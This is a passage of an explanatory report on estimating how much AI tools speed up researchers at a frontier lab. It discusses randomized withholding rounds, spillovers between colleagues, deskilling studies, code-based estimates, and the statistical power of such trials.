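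Removing people who break the rule also biases the estimate. Suppose everyone produces 9 units a week with AI. Of the 30 staff assigned to work without it, 20 would produce 6 units if they complied, and the other 10, who rely on AI more, would produce 3. The average without AI would be 5, so the true u is 9/5, or 1.8. If those 10 secretly use AI and the lab drops them, the remaining 20 give 9/6, or 1.5. If the lab keeps all 30 and corrects for take-up, it also gets 1.5, because that method estimates the effect only for people who complied. Once the heaviest users have broken the rule, the lab has no record of what they would have produced without AI, so preventing violations is much better than correcting for them.

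Staff have little reason to admit breaking the rule if doing so could hurt their careers, so an amnesty helps. In a single trial, the organizers can announce it at the end, after everyone has decided whether to comply. In a standing program, staff would know about it from the second round on, which would make admissions more honest but the rule easier to break. The lab could limit this by making admissions anonymous and asking only how much AI each person used, which would give it a rough value for k without revealing who cheated.

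Incentives are harder to get right. Paskov and colleagues observe that strong rewards for performance make a trial more realistic but tempt the control group to cheat. METR's volunteers, who rarely cheated, had little at stake. A researcher with a deadline and a promotion review has far more reason to cheat. The lab could leave the week without AI out of her performance review, but she might work less hard that week, which would make u too high.

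### Withholding from whole teams

Randomizing whole teams makes the estimate less precise, but it prevents researchers without AI from having a teammate run queries for them, because their teammates have lost AI too. The result also includes part of g, since team members no longer get new AI-assisted code, data or reviews from one another.

The lab would have to define a team by who works together, which the organization chart may not show. It could group people who review each other's code or share a training run, just as the firm in Bloom and Moore's trial grouped its staff by customer. It could not group people by shared repository, Slack workspace or cluster, because that would put the whole lab in one group.

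### Varying the share withheld

To measure b and g separately, the lab can vary how many people lose AI in each team. Hudgens and Halloran set out a two-stage design for this in 2008, which *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) explains. Researchers first assign each group at random to a level of treatment, such as none, half or all of its members. They then choose at random which members of each group get it. The design requires partial interference, meaning that people affect others in their own group but nobody outside it.

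The example lab could run such a round with its usual 30 people. It would randomly choose one team to lose AI entirely and four teams in which five members each would lose it, and leave the other 55 teams alone. If b = 0.5, g = 0.2 and a researcher in a lab without AI produces 6 units a week, the expected results are as follows.

| Team | Withheld members | Members with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI (1 team) | 6.0 | None |
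| Half have AI (4 teams) | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Everyone has AI (55 teams) | None | 12.1 |

The full effect is 12.1/6.0, or 2.01. People without AI in the mixed teams produce about 12% more than people in the team with no AI. Neither group has AI, so this difference is all spillover. Five of their nine teammates in the mixed teams have AI, so they get five ninths of g. If g acts in proportion to the share of teammates with AI, the spillover from all nine would be about 22%, since e^0.2 is about 1.22. Within the mixed teams, the ratio is 10.8/6.7, or 1.61. It is slightly below 1.65 because each person with AI has four teammates who also have it, while each person without AI has five.

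*Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) describes the same two ways of measuring spillovers. Researchers can compare untreated people in treated groups with people in groups where nobody was treated, or compare groups in which different shares of people were treated. Its example is a trial of mailings about school students. In treated households with several eligible students, the researchers picked one at random to be the subject of the mailings, so they could measure any spillover to the others.

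*Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2017) proves that varying the share of people treated across groups makes spillovers measurable, but makes the simple comparison between treated people and groups with no treatment less precise. The paper also shows that researchers can't separate the spillover from the direct effect if every group has the same share treated, or if every group is treated either entirely or not at all. Its method assumes that average output depends on how many teammates have AI and not on which ones. Withholding AI from the person who maintains a team's data pipeline may do more damage than withholding it from someone else, but random selection should even this out over many rounds.

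One round would give a very rough estimate of g, because only one team has no AI at all. A standing program can pool its rounds, and twelve rounds would provide 12 teams without AI and 48 mixed teams. *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) suggests repeating two-stage designs to follow how spillovers change over time. A lab would have reason to do this, because g may grow as agents take over more of the shared work, or shrink as their output becomes too much to review.

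Partial interference is the assumption most likely to fail at a frontier lab. Baird and colleagues warn that the share researchers assign can differ from the share people actually experience. In one trial they cite, researchers sampled every fourth household in a neighborhood and offered treatment to 80% of those, so only 20% of the neighborhood received an offer. The example lab would have a similar problem if half of a researcher's close collaborators worked in other teams. When her whole team lost AI, half of her collaborators would still have it. The lab would measure an effect of e^(0.5 + 0.1), or 1.82, and mistake it for the full effect of 2.01.

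The lab can check whether one team's AI use affects other teams by seeing whether the teams that depend on its work slow down, while others don't, when it loses AI. But this check would miss an effect that reaches every team equally, such as a better shared codebase. Only switching off AI for the whole lab could reveal that effect, and even then the code that AI wrote in earlier weeks would remain.

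### Mapping who works with whom

Another approach uses the actual network of collaborators instead of fixed groups. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) uses an exposure mapping, a rule that sorts people into a few categories according to their own treatment and that of the people connected to them. The example lab might use four categories, based on whether a researcher has AI and whether all of their close collaborators have it. It could identify collaborators from code reviews and shared projects.

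Comparing the categories directly would not be fair, because well-connected people are more likely to have a collaborator without AI. With a 5% draw, the chance of having at least one is 64% for someone with 20 collaborators and 14% for someone with three. The lab ran the draw, so it knows these probabilities exactly and can weight each person by the inverse of the probability of being in their category. Among people with at least one collaborator without AI, someone with three collaborators would then count about seven times and someone with 20 about 1.6 times.

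An ordinary trial uses the simplest exposure mapping, in which only a person's own treatment matters. If every possible draw counted as a different exposure for every person, the lab could estimate nothing. Aronow and Samii leave it to the analyst's judgment to choose a mapping between these extremes. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) stresses that Aronow and Samii's main results depend on specifying the exposures correctly. A mapping based on code reviews, for example, would miss an agent that connects everyone by answering questions in a company-wide channel.

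A small draw also produces little variation in how many teammates lack AI. In teams of ten, most comparison staff have zero or one such teammate, and very few have more than two. Even if the model is correct and teammates' results are otherwise unrelated, one round's estimate of g would be about three times as uncertain as its estimate of b. The lab would also have to predict what happens when all of someone's teammates lose AI from cases where only one or two did. For someone with three collaborators, the chance that all three lose AI in the same round is about one in 8,000. Exposure mapping works better when combined with a two-stage design, which deliberately creates teams with little or no AI.

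### What workplace trials reveal about spillovers

Workplace trials of AI provide little evidence about the size of g. In the Procter & Gamble trial, either both members of a pair had AI or neither did, so nobody without AI worked with a partner who had it. Workers in the Microsoft 365 Copilot trial had too few colleagues with licenses to resemble staff at a frontier lab. Microsoft's GitHub Copilot trial randomized some developers by team and others individually. A larger effect among those randomized by team would suggest a positive spillover, but take-up was probably too low to detect one.

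For AI research, even the sign of g, the effect of colleagues' AI use on the output of people without AI, is uncertain. Colleagues' AI use could raise that output by improving shared code, or lower it by crowding the cluster or producing too many changes to review. A lab that runs only ordinary rounds should therefore describe its result as the uplift for one person whose colleagues keep AI. It could also run two-stage rounds twice a year and use them to adjust the ordinary results. If the two-stage rounds found that colleagues' AI raised the output of people without AI by 22%, the lab would multiply an ordinary result of 1.65 by 1.22 and report a full effect of about 2.01, with an error range that includes the uncertainty in both estimates.

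## What a week without AI does and does not measure

Most people want to know how much researchers would produce if AI tools had never existed. Even if nobody broke the rule and no colleague helped, a withholding round would instead measure how much they produce in a week after losing tools they rely on. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee who had not personally written any code for about five months. If that employee lost AI for a week, their output would be that of someone out of practice.

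### Three outputs instead of two

For a given group of staff, let A be their weekly output with AI, R their output in a week when the lab removes it, and N what they would produce if AI had never arrived. A round estimates A/R, but anyone asking how much AI has sped up research wants A/N. The difference between them is a factor of N/R:

A/R = A/N × N/R

If A = 200, R = 80 and N = 100, the round gives a u of 2.5, although AI has only doubled output. The extra factor of 1.25 comes from the staff's dependence on AI. A delayed rollout, such as Microsoft's trial of GitHub Copilot, can still measure N in its control group, but a frontier lab where everyone already uses AI no longer can.

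Survey questions can blur the same distinction. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without access to any AI. Some respondents may have imagined losing AI that day, and others a career without it. (Anthropic itself thought the true figure was somewhat lower.)

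A/R is the right ratio for estimating what the lab would lose in the first week of an outage, or if a government cut off its models. But Anthropic's policy threshold compares the company's progress with its pace before AI contributed much, so it requires N.

R can also be higher than N, because staff without AI tools still benefit from their colleagues' AI and may have learned useful methods from their own earlier use. If R were 125 and N were 100, the round would give 1.6 instead of the correct 2.0.

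### Work that waits for the tools to come back

Suppose a researcher who could produce 80 units in a withheld week puts off 10 of them because her agents can finish them the following Monday. She produces 70 units that week and 210 the week after. If the lab compares those two weeks, it gets 210/70 = 3.0. If it instead compares her output in the withheld week with her colleagues' output that same week, it gets 200/70, or about 2.9, which is still too high.

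The lab can correct this by adding her two weeks together. She produced 280 units in total, while a typical colleague who had AI both weeks produced 400. The week without AI therefore reduced her output by 120 units, so R is 200 − 120 = 80, and A/R is 2.5 again.

This correction fails if she reorders her work instead of leaving some undone. Suppose she normally spends 20 hours a week coding and 20 planning. Planning yields 3 units an hour with or without AI, while coding yields 7 with AI and 1 without. She produces 140 + 60 = 200 units in a normal week, and would produce 20 + 60 = 80 on the same schedule without AI. If she spends the whole withheld week planning, she produces 120, and the lab estimates u at 200/120, or about 1.7. The next week she has no planning left, so she codes with AI for 40 hours and produces 280. Her two-week total is 400, the same as her colleagues', so the correction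 would imply that AI is worth nothing to her.

She could do this only because the round was short. If AI never came back, she would run out of things to plan. The lab could record how people divide their hours, then apply each person's usual division to the hourly output it observes without AI. That would give 80 units in this example. But the lab can't observe her hourly coding output if she does no coding, so the rules might require some of each kind of work.

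### Evidence that people do worse after having AI

A study of doctors in Poland is a rare case with rough figures for all three outputs. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four centers. In late 2021 the centers introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and as part of a separate randomized trial they switched it on or off depending on the date. The main outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

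| Output | Conditions | Colonoscopies with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| N (approximately) | Three months before the software arrived | 28.4% (226 of 795) |
| R | Later days without the software | 22.4% (145 of 648) |
| A | Later days with the software | 25.3% (186 of 734) |

A/R is 1.13, so a trial run after the software arrived would suggest that it helped. A/N is 0.89, which suggests that the doctors found fewer adenomas with the software than they used to find without it. Chance could explain either difference, but it is less likely to explain the fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, which has an interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the software's benefit because doctors in the control groups had become worse at working without it.

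The before-and-after comparison was not randomized, so the fall may have other causes. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies almost doubled, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of nearly 28 years' experience could lose real skill in three months or had only changed their habits. The falls were largest at the centers that started with the highest rates, which may partly reflect a return to normal after an unusually good period. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations, and finds no other direct evidence of deskilling.

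A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before they had the software, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment, only the less experienced doctors' improvement with the software was statistically significant. They had gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

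Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using the software on some days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A slump among people who expect their tools back soon may fade once the tools are gone for good. Researchers in a one-week round are in much the same position as the Polish doctors.

Randomized experiments have found a loss too, but on much simpler work. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave some online participants an AI assistant for a series of problems, then removed it without warning for three more. The scores of participants who never had the assistant correspond to N, and the scores of those who lost it correspond to R. In the larger of two experiments with fractions, people who lost the assistant solved 71% of the final problems,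 compared with 77% for those who never had it. In a reading test the figures were 76% and 89%. N/R was therefore about 1.1 for fractions and 1.2 for reading, after sessions of about 15 minutes.

Part of that gap is missed practice, since the people without AI had just worked through the earlier problems themselves. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they don't know how long the effect lasts. They also paid people the same whether or not their answers were right, and a researcher probably cares more about her own project than these participants cared about fractions.

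R can be low even if nobody has forgotten anything, because people who use AI may never learn some skills. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial, supported by Anthropic, in which 52 programmers completed two tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, half of them with a chat assistant. All of them then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the rest averaged 67% (Anthropic, *AI assistance coding skills*), with the largest gap on debugging questions. The median programmer in the group without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the group with AI, and Shen and Tamkin think that fixing those errors taught people how the library worked. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

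The trial covered about an hour of learning, and the participants had no job that depended on knowing the library. Their quiz scores also seemed to depend on how they used AI. Those who asked for explanations averaged 65% or more, while those who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged below 40%, though each group had only a few people. At a frontier lab, agents may have written most of the code that uses an internal library. In that case, a researcher who loses AI has to learn in a week what she would otherwise have picked up over months.

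These studies make it likely that R is below N for some people, but they can't show whether the gap at a frontier lab is 5% or 50%.

### Effort and expectation

Researchers whose AI tools are withheld know that they have lost them, and expectations alone can change how people work. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

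Staff without AI tools might use the week to slow down, or try to show how much they need the tools. If this lowers R from 80 to 72, the result is 2.8 instead of 2.5. They might also work evenings out of pride. If that raises R from 80 to 88, the result is 2.3.

Some loss of effort may come from using AI rather than from being in a trial. In two of their three experiments, Liu and colleagues found that people who had lost AI skipped significantly more problems than people who never had it. In the reading test, they skipped 8% of problems, compared with 1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, so working without AI feels harder. A researcher who gives up for this reason would probably do the same in a real outage, so her impatience should count toward R. A researcher who slows down to make a point about the program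 wouldn't slow down in a real outage, but the output records would look the same in both cases.

Records of hours worked would show some changes in effort. In rounds that withhold only the newest model, the lab could also hide which model people are using, though they might guess from its output.

### Why the ratio drifts from round to round

Suppose the example lab measures a u of 2.0 one year and 2.5 the next. Better tools could have raised A from 200 to 250 while R stayed at 100. Or A could have stayed at 200 while R fell to 80 because people were out of practice. The lab can't easily tell which happened by comparing A and R separately with last year's values, because its projects have changed and a unit of research this year is not the same as a unit last year.

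Hiring can also move the ratio. Suppose established researchers produce 200 units with AI and 100 without, while recruits who learned the job with agents produce 200 and 50. If recruits grow from a tenth of the staff to half, average R falls from 95 to 75 and u rises from 2.1 to 2.7, even though the tools are no better and nobody has lost any skill. The ratio also rises when researchers take on projects that make sense only with agents, because a week without AI then becomes less productive even for someone whose skills are intact.

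Records of AI use don't settle the matter. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such records are far better at showing people use the skills they already have than at showing them gain new ones. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) notes that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted output even if one uses AI to avoid practice and the other uses it to practice better. They would have the same A but different R. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site that doesn't enforce limits on AI, and linked them to the rosters of in-person contests that ban it. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who used AI to support their practice and excluding those who used it to replace practice.

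### Telling better tools from rustier people

Fixed tasks would give the lab a constant unit of output. Once a year, a random group of staff could spend a day on set research problems without AI. If their scores held steady while u rose, loss of skill would be an unlikely explanation for the rise. The lab would need new versions of equal difficulty each year so that nobody could remember the answers. A falling score would be harder to interpret, because it might reflect skills that researchers no longer need.

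The lab could keep an old model available and give it to some people in each round. That model never improves, so if output with it rises relative to output without AI, the cause must be changes in people or their work. The comparison would be less clear if staff forgot how to get good results from the old model.

An occasional four-week round would show whether R recovers. If staff without AI produced 80, 90, 96 and 98 units over the four weeks, they would probably be getting back into practice, and u would fall from 2.5 to about 2.0. Postponed work could cause a similar rise as deadlines approached, but in that case output should jump in the first week after AI returns. If output started at 120 and fell, staff would probably have started with the tasks that need AI least and then run out of them.

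A less burdensome option is to use washout days, leaving the first day or two of each round out of the comparison so that people have time to adjust. Budzyń and colleagues similarly excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each center after the software arrived. Suppose a researcher without AI produces 10, 14, 18, 19 and 19 units from Monday to Friday, while her colleagues with AI each produce 40 a day. Over the whole week u is 2.5, but from Wednesday on it is 2.1. The lab should fix the number of washout days in advance and report both figures, since the slow start is part of the effect of removing the tools. Daily figures for research would be very rough, so the lab would have to average them over many people.

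None of these methods observes N. That would require a lab that had trained its people and chosen its projects without AI.

### From faster researchers to a faster lab

Even an exact value of A/N for every researcher would not show how much faster the lab makes progress. When one part of a process speeds up, the other parts limit the pace of the whole, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of a project's time goes on work that AI makes s times as fast, the speed-up for the whole project is

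1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.6 and s = 8, the project goes 2.1 times as fast. If AI did that work instantly, the project would still go only 2.5 times as fast.

Anthropic says that human code review became a bottleneck as its staff produced more code. Withholding AI from 30 of the example lab's 600 researchers would hardly shorten the queue for human review, so an ordinary round can't show how quickly code would get through review if nobody had AI.

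Some of the extra output, like the dashboards in METR's example, is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make the fixes, but Anthropic would probably have left the errors unfixed without AI.

Computing power limits progress too. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

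speed-up of the lab = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

If compute is fixed, an A/N of 2.0 makes the lab about 1.5 times as fast. Mistakenly using an A/R of 2.5 instead would give 1.7 times. Doubling the lab's pace through researcher uplift alone would take an uplift of about 3.5. The exponents reflect a judgment about how much labor and compute matter, and a withholding round can't test them because both groups share the same cluster.

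### What eight times as much code implies

In July 2026 Kwa tried to infer the uplift of Anthropic's researchers from the eightfold rise in code per person, without any trial. The simplest version of his model treats research output Y as a combination of code c and everything else e, such as choosing experiments and interpreting them:

Y = c^β × e^(1 − β)

β is again the share of time spent coding before AI. If code increases by a factor of M and the rest stays the same, output increases by M^β. Kwa set β at 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With M = 8, that gives a u of √8, or 2.83.

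This version assumes that code can substitute for other work to a moderate degree (σ = 1). Kwa's more general formula allows other values of σ, but it requires g, the increase in code written per hour of coding, and Anthropic reported only the increase in total code. He therefore used a second equation that follows from the same model:

M = g^σ / u^(σ − 1)

With M = 8, the two equations give g and u for each value of σ.

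| How easily code substitutes for other work | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (σ = 0.5) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (σ = 1) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (σ = 2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

If extra code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so they could write eight times as much only if each hour of coding had become vastly more productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time coding, and a smaller speed-up is enough. The estimates of u stay close together partly by luck, because an eightfold increase is near the point where σ has no effect on u. Near σ = 1, that effect is proportional to (ln M)²/2 − ln M, which is zero when M = e², or about 7.4.

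The choice of β matters much more. Kwa acknowledged substantial uncertainty about β but used 0.5 throughout. The simple version gives a u of 1.9 with β = 0.3 and 4.3 with β = 0.7, and u is below 2 for any β below a third.

Another objection is that the new code may be worth less per line. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up low-stakes code much more than high-stakes code, his estimates fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines to do the same job. Among ten developers in METR's first trial, tasks with AI allowed added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines as tasks without it, with a central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is inflated by that much, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's range falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that wordiness accounts for much more than a factor of two. Code per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times its old level between late 2025 and the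 second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of it at the start of that period.

The model's assumption that researchers divide their time optimally may also be wrong, since some may write code because it is fun. Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that low-value code might account for another factor of about two. He put the real increase closer to 2.5-fold, which would make u about 1.6 in the simple version.

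Kwa's assumption that AI gave no help outside coding makes his estimate of 2.83 too low. If AI made other work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise to 3.2. His own central estimate is about 2.5. He also argues that a high figure for researchers doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its overall pace of progress. An uplift of 2.83 speeds up the lab by a factor of only 1.77 under Greenblatt's formula.

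Kwa's baseline is the period from 2021 to 2024, when Anthropic's staff still wrote most of their own code. His method is therefore meant to estimate A/N, and researchers who have since lost their skills don't inflate the result as they would in a withholding round. But he attributes the whole increase in code to AI, and his result depends on a guess at β, which Anthropic could improve by studying how its researchers used to spend their time. If a lab's rounds gave a u of 3.1 and this method gave 2.5, the difference could be due to staff having grown dependent on AI or to a wrong value of β.

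## How many withheld weeks a small and varied staff must supply

Chance could also explain a gap between 3.1 and 2.5. If the true u were 2.5, the estimate from a single round at the example lab would be off by at least 0.6 about one time in 18, even with perfect records and no contamination. That figure depends on the ordinary variation in people's weekly output, and the lab needs more weeks without AI if output varies more.

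### The smallest uplift a round can detect

The analysis works in logarithms, which turn ratios into differences. The lab takes the log of each person's output for the week, averages it within each group, and subtracts the withheld average from the comparison average to estimate log u. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial has a good chance of detecting, usually 80%. Here it is

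minimum detectable log u = 2.8 · σ · √(1/n₁ + 1/n₀)

The lab withholds AI tools from n₁ staff and compares them with n₀ others, and σ is the standard deviation of log weekly output. The two groups' averages have variances σ²/n₁ and σ²/n₀, which add when the lab subtracts one average from the other. The square root of that sum is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate.

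The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, which come from two conventions. Analysts usually call a result significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens only 5% of the time when there is no effect. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all trials would miss significance. For 80% of trials to reach it, the conventional target, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors larger.

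Suppose the standard deviation of one person's weekly log output is 0.6, so that in about two thirds of weeks she produces between 0.55 and 1.8 times her typical output. With 30 withheld staff and 570 comparison staff, the standard error for one round is 0.112 and the minimum detectable effect is 0.315, which corresponds to an uplift factor of about 1.37 (e^0.315). Running twelve rounds divides the standard error by √12 and lowers the minimum detectable uplift factor to about 1.10.

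Even an unlimited number of comparison staff would reduce a round's standard error by only 2.5%. Withholding AI from 300 people at once would let a single round detect an effect of 1.15, but every withheld week reduces the lab's research output.

At these sizes, the lab can easily tell whether AI helps at all. A doubling of output is more than six standard errors from no effect in a single round. Telling one large uplift from another is harder. If the estimate from one round is 1.5 times the output without AI, the 95% interval runs from 1.20 to 1.87. With the same estimate after twelve rounds, it would run from 1.41 to 1.60.

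Withholding AI from whole teams, which limits help from colleagues, makes the estimate less precise because teammates tend to have good and bad weeks together. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variance in output that teammates have in common. For teams of m people, it multiplies the variance of the estimate by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ

With teams of ten and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so 30 people on three teams provide about as much information as 16 people drawn one by one. The lab could then detect an effect of about 1.54 in one round and 1.13 in twelve. The 1.54 figure is optimistic because the 1.96 rule is unreliable with only three teams.

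The table shows how the results depend on σ, with ρ at 0.1 for teams.

| σ | Individuals, one round | Individuals, twelve rounds | Teams, one round | Teams, twelve rounds | Change in u between two years (individuals / teams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.17 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.06 | 7% / 9% |
| 0.6 | 1.37 | 1.10 | 1.54 | 1.13 | 14% / 19% |
| 1.0 | 1.69 | 1.16 | 2.06 | 1.23 | 24% / 34% |

Changes from one year to the next are harder to detect because both years' estimates contain errors. With σ at 0.6, the lab could detect a rise from 2.0 to about 2.3, or to about 2.4 if it withheld AI from teams.

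Shorter comparisons are even weaker. If u rose from 1.5 in January to 2 in June, comparing those two rounds would detect the rise only 44% of the time. Fitting a straight line to the log estimates from all twelve rounds uses more of the data and could detect a rise from 1.5 to 2 over the year, if the rise was steady.

These limits also affect the less disruptive schedule, in which the lab withholds all AI in two rounds a year and only the newest model in the other ten. Two full rounds can detect an uplift of 1.25. A single round without the newest model would detect a 20% gain only 37% of the time, and a lab that releases a model every month may get only one round per model.

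### Evidence on how much output varies

The values 0.6 and 0.1 are assumptions, and no known study reports either one for researchers at a frontier lab. Trials with programmers give a rough idea of σ, because the standard error can be calculated from the width of a confidence interval. The first METR trial, by Becker and colleagues, had 246 tasks. If those tasks were independent, the trial's interval implies a σ of about 0.6 after adjusting for the developers' forecasts. The same calculation gives about 0.7 for the Google trial by Paradis and colleagues, in which 96 engineers all did one task.

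Both figures describe single tasks. A week contains several tasks, which should average out some of the luck, but a researcher's week may depend on one training run. Tasks also may not be independent. METR's second trial included more than 800 tasks, yet its interval for new developers was only about a fifth narrower, on a log scale, than the first trial's. If those developers supplied most of the tasks, either their times varied more than those in the first trial or each person's tasks tended to go well or badly together.

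People also differ from one another. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's time horizons, which rate AI models by how long people take to do the tasks the models can complete. An error as large as the spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If horizons rise in proportion to human times, that spread is about 0.8 in natural logs, larger than the assumed variation within a person.

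Some measures of output are much noisier than the one in the example, where σ is 0.6 and the standard deviation of weekly output is about two thirds of its average. For pull requests at Microsoft, the standard deviation was about 1.7 times the average, partly because some developers submit far more than others. With a measure that noisy, the smallest uplift a lab could detect would be about 2.4 in one round and 1.3 in twelve. Developers there also completed no pull requests in most weeks, and zero has no logarithm, so a lab using such counts would have to compare group averages directly.

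Data on ρ are even scarcer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines drawn from medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering, recommends that trials that randomize groups report ρ but gives no typical value. The example lab could estimate both numbers from its own records before withholding AI from anyone. It would draw 30 names at random for a past week in which everyone had AI, calculate the ratio between the two groups as if it were a real round, and repeat this thousands of times. The spread of those ratios around 1 would show how much chance alone contributes. Output could vary more in weeks without AI, however, and only real rounds can show whether it does.

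### A warning from advertising

Online advertisers often can't tell whether a campaign paid for itself, even though they can randomize millions of people and record exactly what each one buys. Lewis and Rao (2013), in *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analyzed 25 experiments with US retailers and financial firms. In their representative campaign, the advertiser spent 14 cents per person and needed to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales were $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75.

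With two million people split evenly between seeing the ads and not seeing them, that 35-cent effect is about 3.3 standard errors. With 200,000 people, it is about one standard error, and the experiment would miss a profitable campaign 74% of the time. In the published version, *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the median confidence interval for the return on investment is more than 100 percentage points wide.

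The example lab has an advantage over the advertiser because AI may raise research output by 50% or more, while the advertiser needed to detect a 5% rise in sales. But the value of research may be as uneven as those sales, with a few results worth more than all the others combined. If the standard deviation of research value were also about ten times the average, detecting a doubling would take roughly 1,700 withheld person-weeks, or nearly five years of the program.

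Significant results from weak trials also exaggerate the effect. If AI raises output by only 10%, one round at the example lab would show a significant gain about 13% of the time. An estimate of u must be at least 1.25 to count as a significant gain, so a lab that announced only its significant rounds would overstate u every time. Lewis and Rao point out the same problem in advertising.

### Why research is harder to measure than coding

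Researchers produce fewer, larger pieces of work than programmers do. About 14 milestones a year fall in withheld weeks, and counting them can detect an uplift only if it is about 2.2 or larger, even if every milestone is attributable to the week in which someone reaches it.

In practice, a research result comes from many weeks of work. Suppose a project takes 26 weeks with AI, and u, the speedup from AI, is 2. A week without AI then achieves half as much as usual, which delays the result by half a week. No round could detect that delay, because it appears only about six months later, so the lab has to rely on measures of partial progress, such as graded weekly work.

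A few people may also produce much of a lab's value. Suppose that six of the example lab's 600 researchers produce half of it and that AI has no effect on anyone. The draw would include none of the six in about 73% of rounds. The comparison staff would then produce twice as much per person as the withheld staff, and the lab would estimate u at 2.0. If the draw included one of the six, the estimate would be 0.44.

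Taking logs keeps these few people from dominating the average, but it weights everyone equally. If AI quadruples the output of those six and multiplies everyone else's by 1.5, the log analysis gives a u of about 1.5, even though the lab's total output has risen 2.2-fold. The lab should report both figures, and the interval for the total will be much wider.

Uplift may also differ by role, since an engineer who writes code all day probably gains more from agents than a theorist does. Suppose half the staff are engineers with a u of 1.8 and half are theorists with a u of 1.5. Each group supplies half the data, and the difference between the groups includes the errors of both, so it has four times the variance of the overall estimate. Twelve rounds would be barely enough to detect this gap. The 2026 guidelines likewise recommend four times the usual sample for comparing effects between subgroups.

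Testing many subgroups also produces false findings. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible reasons why AI had slowed their developers down and found evidence for five, but warned that their trial was too small to test so many. If 21 independent explanations were all wrong, testing each at the 5% level would produce at least one significant result about two thirds of the time.

### Getting more from each withheld week

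**Using each person as her own control.** Suppose the standard deviation of log output is 0.8 between people and 0.6 within a person, or 1.0 in total. A round that ignores people's past output can detect only uplifts of 1.69 or more. If the lab subtracts each person's average over twelve earlier weeks with AI, most of the differences between people disappear and it can detect an uplift of 1.39. If it knew everyone's usual output exactly, it could detect 1.37. This method works only if people's usual levels still apply. It would mislead the lab about someone who had just moved from a fast project to a slow one, though random selection would balance such moves across the groups on average.

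**Adjusting for past output.** Subtraction works badly when the lab has little history, because the earlier weeks have noise of their own. With a single earlier week, the detectable uplift is 1.56. A method that online companies call CUPED, short for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data", subtracts only as much as the past actually predicts:

adjusted output = Y − θ·(X − average X), where θ = cov(X, Y) / var(X)

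Y is this week's log output and X is the earlier week's. The adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between X and Y. Here r is 0.64, so the variance falls by 41% and the lab can detect 1.50. The lab has to record X before the draw so that losing AI can't affect X.

Forecasts can serve the same purpose. In METR's first trial, the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI allowed and 0.59 for tasks without it. Adjusting for forecasts this accurate removes 35% to 41% of the variance, which improves precision about as much as adding 50% to 70% more tasks. But adjustment helps little when earlier data don't predict current outcomes. Lewis and Rao adjusted for each customer's earlier purchases and still got very wide confidence intervals.

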